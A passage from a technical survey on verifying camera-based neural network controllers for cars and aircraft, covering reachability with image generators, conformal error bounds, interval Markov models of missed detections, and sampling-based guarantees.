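One requirement Hawkins lists is to report when a network meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. The split bounds of Ghalan and colleagues suit this purpose. A developer could report the range of fog strengths over which the bound stays within the tolerance, instead of a single verdict for fog, and allow automated steering only within that range. The car would then need to measure the fog's strength while driving.

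According to UL, UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, lists topics that a safety case must address. It gives criteria for judging the case but, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, doesn't dictate its form. Its scope, as published by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, includes inaccurate sensor data and the effects of imprecise simulation models.

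The steering study has a serious gap because every image came from the CARLA simulator. A developer would have to show that real fog changes the network's steering in much the same way as rendered fog. A parked car could record the same view in clear weather and in fog, which two separate drives can't do because the car never returns to exactly the same pose. Even a few dozen such image pairs would allow a first comparison with the simulator.

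## How looseness accumulates when the whole drive is verified

In the fog study, Ghalan and colleagues bounded the steering only along the car's normal path. Once fog has pushed the car 0.3 m to the left, its camera records the road from a different pose, and those bounds no longer cover its next steering command. A proof about the whole drive has to cover, at each step, every position the car could have drifted to and every image its camera could record from there. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so looseness in one step enlarges the sets of possible positions and images in the next.

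### Four sets per step

Take a small loop like the one in the car-following section. At each step, the car removes a fifth of the offset that its network perceives, and the network is wrong by at most 0.05 m. The car starts within 0.5 m of the lane centre. To work through one step, an analyst computes four sets:

1. The car's offset lies between −0.5 and 0.5 m.
2. The camera could take any image that belongs to one of those offsets.
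3. From these images, the network estimates offsets between −0.55 and 0.55 m, so the command moves the car by at most 0.11 m to either side.
4. Adding that movement to the starting offset gives a next offset between −0.61 and 0.61 m.

The set has grown even though the car steers towards the centre. The limit of 0.61 m combines a car 0.5 m to the right with a command meant for a car on the left. A car 0.5 m to the right actually receives a command that moves it back by 0.09 to 0.11 m, so it ends up at most 0.41 m from the centre. The calculation includes the mismatched command because it bounds the command first and then combines that bound with every state in the set.

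Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this kind of excess one-step error, and call excess that arises between steps multi-step error. Their method divides the state space into cells and rounds each new set outwards to whole cells, so that there are only finitely many to analyse. With cells 0.1 m wide, ±0.41 m is rounded back out to ±0.5 m, and the proof makes no progress however long it runs.

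| Step | True set | State and command bounded separately | Link kept, rounded after every step | Link kept, rounded after every second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.50 m | ±0.50 m | ±0.50 m | ±0.50 m |
| 2 | ±0.34 m | ±0.74 m | ±0.50 m | ±0.40 m |
| 4 | ±0.23 m | ±1.09 m | ±0.50 m | ±0.30 m |
| 6 | ±0.17 m | ±1.59 m | ±0.50 m | ±0.30 m |

Every column uses the same car and network. In the long run, the true set shrinks to ±0.05 m. Rounding after every third step would shrink the proven set to ±0.20 m.

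Small cells also reduce the one-step error. If a car is known to be between 0.4 and 0.5 m from the centre, the command moves it back by 0.07 to 0.11 m. Even without the link, the next offset is then at most 0.43 m instead of 0.61 m. But the rounding still turns 0.43 m into 0.5 m, so with a method that works cell by cell, the bound can stay at 0.5 m.

### An image generator in place of the camera

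The second of the four sets is the hardest to compute, because usually no formula describes all the images a camera could take from a given position. Yang and Rinard had one for their simple road scene. For scenes without such a formula, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to produce the images.

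They used a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator takes a state and a few random numbers, called latent variables, and produces an image. A second network is trained to distinguish generated images from recorded ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the second network classifies as recorded. The latent variables account for details of the image that the state doesn't determine, such as skid marks or the position of the next dash in the centreline.

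The image source and the controller form one longer network, as with the fog blends. Here the network has four inputs (two for the state and two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels.

The example was an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and steering by a camera on its wing. Katz and colleagues recorded 10,000 images along 200 m of one runway in a flight simulator and shrank them to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They divided the range of possible sideways positions and headings into 16,384 cells. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided its initial heading error is reasonably small, and that it settles near the centre.

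### Composing and unrolling

To reduce the one-step error, Cai and colleagues use a method they call composition. They attach the equations of motion to the end of the network, so the verifier bounds the next state directly and keeps the link between state and command. To reduce the multi-step error, they use a method they call unrolling, which chains two or three copies of the whole sequence (generator, controller, motion) and rounds to cells only at the end of the chain.

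On the aircraft, composition initially failed because α,β-CROWN's rough bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations of motion is infinite. Cai and colleagues switched to nnenum, which analyses ReLU networks exactly, and enclosed the nonlinear equations between linear ones.

| Method | Reachable cells two steps after starting in one cell | Cells in the settled set | Time until it settles | Computing time |
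|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not reported |
| With composition | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 h |
| With composition and two-step unrolling | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 h |

A settled set is invariant, so the guarantee has no time limit. The true set lies within the 240 cells, so the original method's set is at least 2.75 times the size of the true set. Unrolling removed 37% of the cells that composition had left, but took about 77 times the computing time. The computing times come from the paper's extended version (2024) and are only a rough guide, because they add up the work of several different machines.

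The extra accuracy wasn't needed to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway in the original setup, but small changes made it necessary. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, only two-step unrolling could still prove it, and the original method and composition alone both failed. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method failed and both improved versions succeeded.

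### Why a slower controller was easier to prove safe

The second system brakes a car for a stationary vehicle ahead. Its state is the distance to that vehicle (0 to 60 m) and the car's speed (0 to 30 m/s), divided into 100 × 100 cells. The generator takes the distance and four latent variables and produces a 32 × 32 image, in greyscale for a convolutional controller or in colour for one with transformer layers. The competition benchmark that joins an image generator to a distance network uses the same arrangement. A state counts as safe if the car stops before it hits the vehicle, however long that takes.

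With a command every 0.05 s, simulations found collisions in 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Composition alone proved none of the other cells safe, even the one where the car is almost 60 m from the obstacle and nearly stationary. At a speed of at most 0.3 m/s, the car moves at most 1.5 cm in one step, but that can take it into the next cell. Rounding then adds the whole of that cell, which is 60 cm wide. When this repeats at every step, the calculation has the car approaching at 12 m/s, at least 40 times its real speed, until it reaches the obstacle.

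Unrolling three steps proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. Cai and colleagues then tried slower controllers, which issue fewer commands per second and therefore need fewer roundings. Sorting the results for the convolutional controller by the time between roundings shows how much this one quantity explains:

| Time between roundings | Commands per second | Steps unrolled | Cells proved safe |
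|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 | 3 | 6,035 |

Pairs with the same interval give almost the same result, even though the controllers run at different rates. (The appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 commands per second, and this table follows the main text.) The slowest controller leaves only 348 cells undecided, but it brakes slightly worse, with collisions in 3,617 cells instead of 3,463. Selecting the controller with the most certified cells would therefore select the one that crashes most often in simulation.

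Three-step unrolling took 374 hours for the convolutional controller and 3,609 hours (about 150 days on one machine) for the transformer version. At ten commands a second, the transformer proof covered 5,707 cells and left 776 undecided. Cai and colleagues found it impractical to unroll more than three steps, and they warn that the time could grow exponentially if the state had more than two variables. A car that both steers and brakes needs at least four variables: offset, heading, distance and speed.

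*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) shows that the undecided cells were a weakness of the verifier. Using the published generator for grey images, it resolved every cell, including the 38% that Cai and colleagues had left open. Akinwande and colleagues first simulate each cell to look for failures, then bound the remaining cells forwards in time with splitting, and unroll several steps only where that isn't enough. For the hardest cells, they also work backwards from the collision and show that the forward and backward sets of states don't overlap. They count a cell as resolved if the simulation finds a failure in it, and mark the whole cell as unsafe even if some of its states are safe.

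They resolved over 80% of the cells on colour images, using their own image model. They call these the first verification results for the colour version, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the results Cai and colleagues report for their transformer.

### Images from eight numbers

Parameshwaran and Wang design the inputs of their image generator so that an engineer can relate them to driving. The generator is part of a variational autoencoder, one half of which compresses an 80 × 64 grey image from the CARLA simulator into eight numbers, while the other half reconstructs the image from them. Images that call for similar steering tend to be close together in this eight-dimensional space. For each range of steering commands, they enclose the matching points in a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and use α,β-CROWN to check that every image generated from it leads to a command in that range.

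The verification covered five requirements for two steering networks, one modelled on the Nvidia design and the other ResNet18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights in its usual form. Two requirements concern the direction of steering. The other three divide the commands into left (−0.4 to −0.1), roughly straight (−0.1 to 0.1) and right (0.1 to 0.4). On clean images, the tool proved all five for both networks in less than a second each.

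To cover changes in brightness or motion blur, they trained a new autoencoder for each type and strength of disturbance. The eight numbers then also describe the disturbance, so the checks stay fast.

| Disturbance | Nvidia-type network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±20% | right-turn range not confirmed | all five proved |
| Brightness ±40% | right-turn range not confirmed | all five proved |
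| Brightness ±50% | not reported | right-turn range and rightward direction not confirmed |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | all five proved | all five proved |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | right-turn range not confirmed | all five proved |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | not reported | all five proved |

The paper labels every unconfirmed requirement "UNSAT", whether the tool found a violation or failed to find a proof, so loose bounds could also have caused these failures. The ranges are wide. If the commands use the same scale as in the fog study, where 1 stands for 70 degrees at the road wheels, the "straight" range allows 7 degrees to either side, about eight times the tolerance Ghalan and colleagues used.

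The polytopes leave out less typical images. Parameshwaran and Wang keep only points within two standard deviations of the average, which would include about 95% of points if each were a single number. If each point consists of eight numbers that vary equally and independently, a ball of that radius contains only about 14% of them. Parameshwaran and Wang also group images by the command that the network itself gives. A road image that the network misclassifies as a right turn would count as a right turn, so the check could not expose the error.

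The study deals with single frames and leaves the closed loop to future work. Of the four sets in the scheme, it provides a compact image set and a quickly computed bound on the command set, but not the starting state set or the next state set.

### Images from the geometry of the scene

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the scene into objects and describes how each one moves across the image as the state changes, instead of using learned images. In a two-link robot arm, for example, the first link rotates about a fixed point and the second rotates about the end of the first. The tool DeepG then computes upper and lower bounds for each pixel of each object, and the method combines the objects into one image, accounting for which is in front.

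Each limit is a linear function of the object's movement instead of a fixed number, which keeps information that the boxes in Yang and Rinard's road study lose. Suppose that, as an object moves, one pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while another darkens from 0.8 to 0.2. Their sum is always 1. Fixed limits for each pixel would allow any sum from 0.4 to 1.6, but linear limits give exactly 1 because they tie both pixels to the same movement.

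The controllers have six fully connected layers and receive colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 values, as many as DAVE receives. They perform three standard control tasks, none involving driving: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up the two-link arm. For the largest images, computing the limits on the pixels took 4 to 26 seconds per step, depending on the task.

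Estornell and colleagues obtained usable state sets several steps ahead. The gap between the proven limits and the outermost simulated states widened with every step, most for the second link of the arm. Part of the gap comes from one-step error, because the method bounds the command and then combines those bounds with the whole set of states, as in the numerical example. The gap also grew faster with 100 × 100 images than with smaller ones, but each image size had its own controller, so image size may not be the cause.

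They tested only movement, not changes in brightness or noise in individual pixels. An analyst could include noise by widening the pixel limits, as in Yang and Rinard's method, but would then face the 30,000 independent numbers that made Neurify's pixel-wise checks of DAVE so hard. In a closed loop, the extra error would also enter at every step. If noise added 0.03 m to the estimation error in the numerical example, even a calculation with no looseness would settle at ±0.08 m instead of ±0.05 m.

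### Missing images and surplus images

If a generator fails to produce some images that the camera does take, the proof doesn't cover them. If it produces images that no camera would take, the proof is still valid, but the bounds are looser. Much of the dispute over generators arises because some researchers worry about the first error and others about the second.

Estornell and colleagues object that learned images can leave out some real ones, so a set of states computed from them may not contain every state the real system can reach and isn't a true outer limit. Cai and colleagues accept that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, but they defend the method as a form of analysis that goes beyond simulations and tests.

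The braking proof leaves out more than this general warning suggests. According to the extended version, the generator's four latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. All four fall in that range in about four of every billion draws. Different draws may produce similar images, but the proof still covers little more than one appearance of the scene at each distance. In the aircraft proof, the two latent variables were uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in training. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range, so their proof covers 64% of the draws.

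Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) address surplus images in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They argue that because latent variables have no physical meaning, analysts must choose wide ranges for them, which makes the image set far larger than what the camera produces. (The braking study had gone to the opposite extreme.) Their generator has no latent variables and returns exactly one image for each state. It is trained to reproduce most accurately the pixels that affect the controller, and to generate images that the controller reacts to as it does to the originals.

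Geng and colleagues report that this generator matched the camera better than an adversarial one on CARLA braking and three control exercises. The interval between the proven best and worst safety margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The narrowing is only partly a reduction in looseness, because the new proofs also cover fewer images. The generator returns the same image whenever the car is in the same place, so the proofs don't cover changes in light.

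Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation but give it physical meaning. Their generator takes the state and a few measurable conditions, such as lighting, as inputs, so an engineer can tell which conditions the proof covers. It reproduces images withheld from training more accurately than adversarial generators with up to 130 times as many parameters, and it trains in under a minute. The proof lets the conditions change freely from one step to the next, as with the fog strengths in the steering study. It therefore covers light that flickers ten or twenty times a second, which makes the result more conservative than necessary for steady daylight.

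### How large the gap is and how to cover it

To measure how much their generator misses, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest image that the generator can produce for the same state. The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The measure exposed a failed version of the generator that left out large parts of the centreline dashes. They also found that the controller's estimates and the aircraft's path were similar whether the images were generated or original.

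The distances are harder to interpret as a safety margin. Spread evenly over 128 pixels, a distance of 1 is a change of about 22 grey levels in each pixel, and a distance of 0.1 is a change of about two. To extend the guarantee to all images within a given distance, the analyst would have to add every change up to that size to every generated image. Katz and colleagues left combining generated images with noise to future work. They also measured the distance only for training images, which the generator was most likely to reproduce closely.

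It may be more efficient to compare the controller's commands for the two images. Parameshwaran and Wang assume a limit on this difference, but their figure of about 1% of the command is a target, not a measured result. Geng and colleagues reduce the difference during training, though only on average over sampled states. If an analyst could establish a firm limit, the proof could add it to the command set at every step, just as the car-following proof adds the nominal error to the certified deviation. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead combines a generator with statistical tail bounds to give a guarantee that holds with high probability.

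The original images in the aircraft and CARLA studies come from simulators, so a small measured gap shows that the generator imitates the simulator well. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) suggests a way to start from photographs of real places instead. It computes limits on all the images visible from a continuous range of camera positions in a Gaussian splat scene, a model made of many soft, coloured blobs that software can fit to photographs. The limits follow from the geometry of the blobs, so no image generator has to be trained. The proof would still depend on how well the blobs match the road, and photographs from one clear afternoon would not show how the road looks in fog.

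## Error bounds that hold with high probability instead of always

An analyst can avoid using an image generator by driving the car, recording how far the network's estimates are from the true state, and computing a limit that future errors will stay below with a stated probability. A verifier then checks the controller against that limit. (The LaneNet study worked in the opposite direction, starting from the tolerable errors.) The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network can be any size. The limit also includes the nominal error, because the errors are measured from the true state.

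### The 95th of 99 errors

The usual way to compute such a limit is conformal prediction. Suppose an analyst sorts 99 calibration errors, one from each of 99 test drives, and takes the 95th smallest as the limit. A new drive then adds a hundredth error. If the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the limit only if it is among the five largest, so it stays within the limit with probability at least 95%.

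For N calibration errors and a permitted failure chance α, the limit is the error at position

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The errors can follow any distribution. If the required position in the sorted list of N calibration errors is greater than N, there is no finite limit, so a finite 95% limit needs at least 19 calibration errors and a finite 99.9% limit needs at least 999.

The 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst could have drawn. An unlucky set contains too few large errors, so its limit is too low. For calibration sets of 99 independent errors, about one in 20 gives a limit that covers less than 91% of new errors.

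### What the 95% leaves out

The 95% is also an average over states, so the limit can be valid and still be worthless to a car in a tight bend. If 4% of the images show tight bends and the network fails on all of them, those failures fit within the permitted 5%.

The 95% also doesn't apply to all the frames of a drive at once. If each frame in a 50-frame drive had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the limit, all 50 would stay within it in only 7.7% of drives (0.95⁵⁰). Large errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but we can't calculate how much higher from single-frame errors alone.

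An analyst can allow for any dependence between frames by dividing the 5% failure chance equally among the 50 frames, which gives each frame 0.1%. This requires at least 999 calibration drives. With exactly 999, the limit for each frame is the largest error recorded at that frame. A ten-minute drive at ten images a second has 6,000 frames and would require at least 119,999 calibration drives.

Keeping only the largest error from each drive requires far less data. With 99 drives, the 95th smallest of these maxima bounds the error in every frame of a new drive with probability at least 95%, regardless of how the errors within a drive depend on one another. However, one difficult place on the route can determine the bound for the whole drive.

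None of these limits is guaranteed to hold when conditions change. Errors from clear-weather drives give no limit for fog or rain. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, the car was never safe in those conditions without their correction. A new controller also changes the conditions, because it takes the car to different positions and so produces different images. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests using robust versions of the method when moving from simulation to reality. These versions raise the limit to allow for a shift of up to a chosen size, which the analyst has to justify.

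### Separate limits for separate places

A single limit is loose because it applies the error from the hardest place everywhere. In the small loop from the car-following section, the car removes a tenth of the offset it perceives at each step. Suppose the error is at most 0.05 m on straight road and 0.30 m in a bend. With a single limit of 0.30 m, we can only prove that the car settles within 0.30 m of the lane centre, even on a long straight. With separate limits, we can prove that it settles within 0.05 m on the straight. If the bend lasts ten steps, the car drifts to at most 0.21 m from the centre, because it leaves the bend before the larger error has had its full effect.

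Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, tested this idea on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from 400 × 600 pixel grey images. Waite and colleagues blurred the images in a way the network had not seen in training, which made its errors much larger in some places than in others. The calibration drives had the same blur, so the limits cover it.

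The study simulated 4,000 drives of 90 steps in a valley 1.8 units wide and kept half for testing. It used 500 of the rest to choose the boundaries between regions and 1,500 to compute the error limits. The search for boundaries gave most weight to places the car visits often and to early steps, because an early error has more time to grow. For each region, the study took the largest error that each drive made there and applied conformal prediction to these values. The tool Verisig then computed the reachable sets.

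| Error limits | Widest range of possible positions at any step |
|---|---|
| One for all positions | 0.939 |
| Four equal regions | 0.230 |
| Five equal regions | 0.520 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 |
| One for each time step | 0.225 |

With a single limit, the car could be almost anywhere in half the valley. Seven optimised regions narrow this range by a factor of eight. The position of the boundaries matters as much as their number, since five equal regions did worse than four.

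Using more regions also has drawbacks. The regions share the permitted 5%, so with seven regions, each gets about 0.7%. If all 1,500 drives cross a region, its limit rises from the 1,426th smallest error to the 1,491st. The computation also takes longer, because when a reachable set crosses a boundary, the verifier has to follow each part separately.

A follow-up paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), tested the time-based method more fairly by giving it more data for tuning. The method's widest range fell from 0.225 to 0.177, so the advantage of using seven regions shrank from about half to about a third. The seven-region method took roughly 256 hours of computing, compared with 48 for the time-based method. Every error stayed within the seven regional limits in 95.2%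 of the 2,000 test drives.

### A racing car and a proven distance to the wall

Geng and colleagues also modelled a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner between walls. A network uses 21 laser distances to estimate the car's heading and position relative to a reference path. A particle filter tracking 2,000 candidate positions then smooths the estimates. The controller always steers fully left or fully right, by 15 degrees. Most of the large perception errors occur near the corner, so the regions divide up the floor plan.

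| Error limits | Proven distance to the wall | Test drives within the limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions | 16.55 cm | 97.1% | 226 h |
| Eight regions | 21.12 cm | 97.4% | 211 h |
| Nine regions | 20.95 cm | 97.5% | 213 h |
| One for each time step, best case | 19.99 cm | 94.7% | 198 h |

Here regional limits gain only about a centimetre, and four regions do worse than the time-based method. A likely reason is that every drive reaches the corner at about the same time, so time-based limits already separate the corner from the straight.

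The bounds can be loose even when the error limits are tight. The steering can switch at every step, so the number of possible paths grows quickly, and the verifier has to merge similar ones. When it kept at most 25 paths separate, it proved that the car stays at least 9 cm from the wall. With 100 paths it proved 21 cm, and allowing more didn't increase the distance. The car, the network and the error limits were the same each time, so the 12 cm difference came entirely from merging.

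The formula gives no finite limit for a region with too few drives. If nine regions share the 5% equally, each needs at least 179. A region that no drive visited uses a neighbouring region's limit. This hardly affects the overall probability, because new drives rarely go there, but nobody has measured the network's error there.

The guarantee is also modest, since it covers five-second drives and allows up to one in 20 to leave the computed set. Counting collisions could give a stronger claim about safety from collisions. If none of the 4,000 recorded drives touched a wall, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.075% of such drives would. Reachability analysis does give the positions the car could occupy at each moment, which helps when planning around other vehicles. It would be more useful if the error limits carried over to a new controller, but Waite and colleagues leave that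 to future work.

### Missed detections and the chance of a collision

The dangerous error for a network that detects obstacles is missing one. A worst-case analysis that can't rule out misses has to allow for one in every frame, and in that case a car that brakes only after a detection hits the obstacle. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the probability of a collision for an automatic braking system that uses the object detector YOLO11.

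An interval Markov decision process lists the states the car can be in and gives a range for the probability of moving from each state to the next. Using ranges instead of single values allows for limited data. The model checker PRISM then computes the lowest and highest probability that the car stops in time.

The ranges come from recorded images, sorted into bins by distance to the obstacle. Suppose YOLO11 detects the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 images in one bin. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical formula, gives a range for the true average detection probability in that bin. If a total error probability of 5% is split evenly across 40 bins, the range is about 0.87 to 0.93.

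This range covers only the average detection probability in the bin, and the probability changes as the car gets closer. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit an S-shaped curve to all the data and widen the range at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the bin. If the curve changes by 0.05, the range becomes 0.82 to 0.98. Narrow bins contain fewer images, so their statistical range is wider, while wide bins need a larger correction for the change in distance.

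The dataset contains 181,000 images recorded in the CARLA simulator during 500 approaches to a parked car at a steady 6 m/s. To check the model, the braking system was then run 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so with 95% confidence the true chance of a collision is between 62% and 70%.

| Model | Did its range contain the measured chance of stopping safely? |
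|---|---|
| Detection rates without any statistical range | for no bin width |
| Statistical range only | for narrow bins only |
| Fitted curve with its own statistical range | not for narrow bins |
| Statistical range, widened using the fitted curve | for every bin width |

The full method therefore correctly flagged a dangerous system, whereas a worst-case analysis would reject a good detector too. Its ranges can be wide, however. In a test with an artificial detector, they were very conservative for wide bins, and 70% of the widening would have been enough.

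The proof assumes that the true detection probability changes no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption "largely" held in their tests, but they don't prove it.

The similarity between neighbouring frames is a bigger concern. Each approach produced about 360 images, or one every 0.6 m, so a 5 m bin contains eight or nine similar images from each run. The statistical formula treats them as independent, so its ranges are too narrow if misses come in groups. The Markov model also assumes that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely, yet it takes several misses in a row to delay braking for long.

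### Random starting states and worst-case images

The 2026 version of the study by Ma and colleagues uses sampling for the starting states and worst-case bounds for the images. They draw 2,000 starting states at random. From each one, α,β-CROWN bounds the steering over all images that a generator can produce, and the equations of motion give the next set of possible positions. After K steps, the car has either provably stayed in its lane or not. The share of all starting states from which the car is safe is then at least

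share proved safe − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

N is the number of sampled states and δ is the chance that the statement is wrong. With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the deduction is 0.030, so even a perfect result guarantees only 97.0%.

The published formula also makes the guarantee looser than necessary. If all 2,000 starting states pass, an exact binomial calculation guarantees a pass rate of at least 99.85% at the same confidence. To guarantee 99.9%, the published formula needs about 1.8 million starting states without a failure, while the exact calculation needs about 3,000.

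A starting state also counts as a failure if the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it safe. Ma and colleagues therefore train the controller to be easier to verify. They penalise wide bounds on the car's position, concentrate training on starting states from which those bounds grow fastest, and gradually lengthen the drives. They report higher guaranteed shares than with three other training methods.

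One test was lane following in CARLA, with a limit of 1.0 m on either side of the lane centre. The generator was trained on 20,000 images from several towns and conditions, and it produces greyscale images of only 8 × 16 pixels. Ten latent variables represent variations such as lighting and road texture.

In a second test, a one-tenth-scale F1Tenth car drove through a miniature city. Ma and colleagues labelled 400 photographs from its camera by hand and used them to adapt the CARLA generator. The limit was again 1.0 m, which would equal 10 m for a full-size car unless the figure is already scaled up.

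This brings real photographs into the method, but the proof still covers only generated images. It assumes that the generator can produce an image within a fixed distance of any image the camera could take. To check this, Ma and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each test image. The average error fell as they increased the number of latent variables, but an average can't confirm that the assumption holds for every image.

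### Choosing between the two

One argument for sampling is that recorded drives can include disturbances nobody thought to describe, such as dirt on the lens, reflections and worn lane markings. A worst-case bound covers only the disturbances the analyst included in the disturbance set. Sampling also works for a detector like YOLO11, or for a network followed by tracking software, without a special relaxation for each component.

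Deliberate tampering is the strongest reason to prefer worst-case bounds. An attacker chooses an image because it causes a large error, so that error is not exchangeable with the calibration errors. Images like those that misled the CILRS steering network would be very unlikely to appear even in thousands of ordinary drives.

Rare inputs are a similar problem. If a certain kind of glare occurs in one drive in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 drives has an 82% chance of missing it. A worst-case bound can cover this glare, but only if somebody has thought to include it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) criticises both approaches for rigidly assuming either bounded errors or a single known distribution.

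The methods also support different claims about the vehicle:

| Method | Claim about the vehicle | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound with an invariant set | It never leaves the safe states. | Every image is in the disturbance set, and the nominal error stays within its limit. |
| Conformal limits with reachability | A new drive stays within the computed positions with probability at least 95%. | The new drive is exchangeable with the calibration drives. |
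| Interval Markov model | The chance of a collision lies within a computed range. | Detection depends only on the modelled state, and the fitted curve captures how it changes. |
| Sampled starts with worst-case images | It stays in its lane for K steps from at least a stated share of starting states. | The generator can closely match every camera image. |

An error bound that holds with 95% probability per drive is far too weak for a car on public roads. A fleet making a million drives a day could exceed the bound on 50,000 of them. Raising the probability to 99.999% would require at least 99,999 calibration drives, and a new network or controller would need a new set.

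An analyst could also combine the two approaches. In the car-following proof, the nominal error was only the largest value in a dataset. Conformal prediction could replace that value with a limit that holds over a whole undisturbed drive with a stated probability. Adding the certified deviation to this limit would then bound the error under tampering within the disturbance set, with the same probability. But tampering can move the car to positions that the calibration drives never reached, so the analyst would have to collect calibration data there too.
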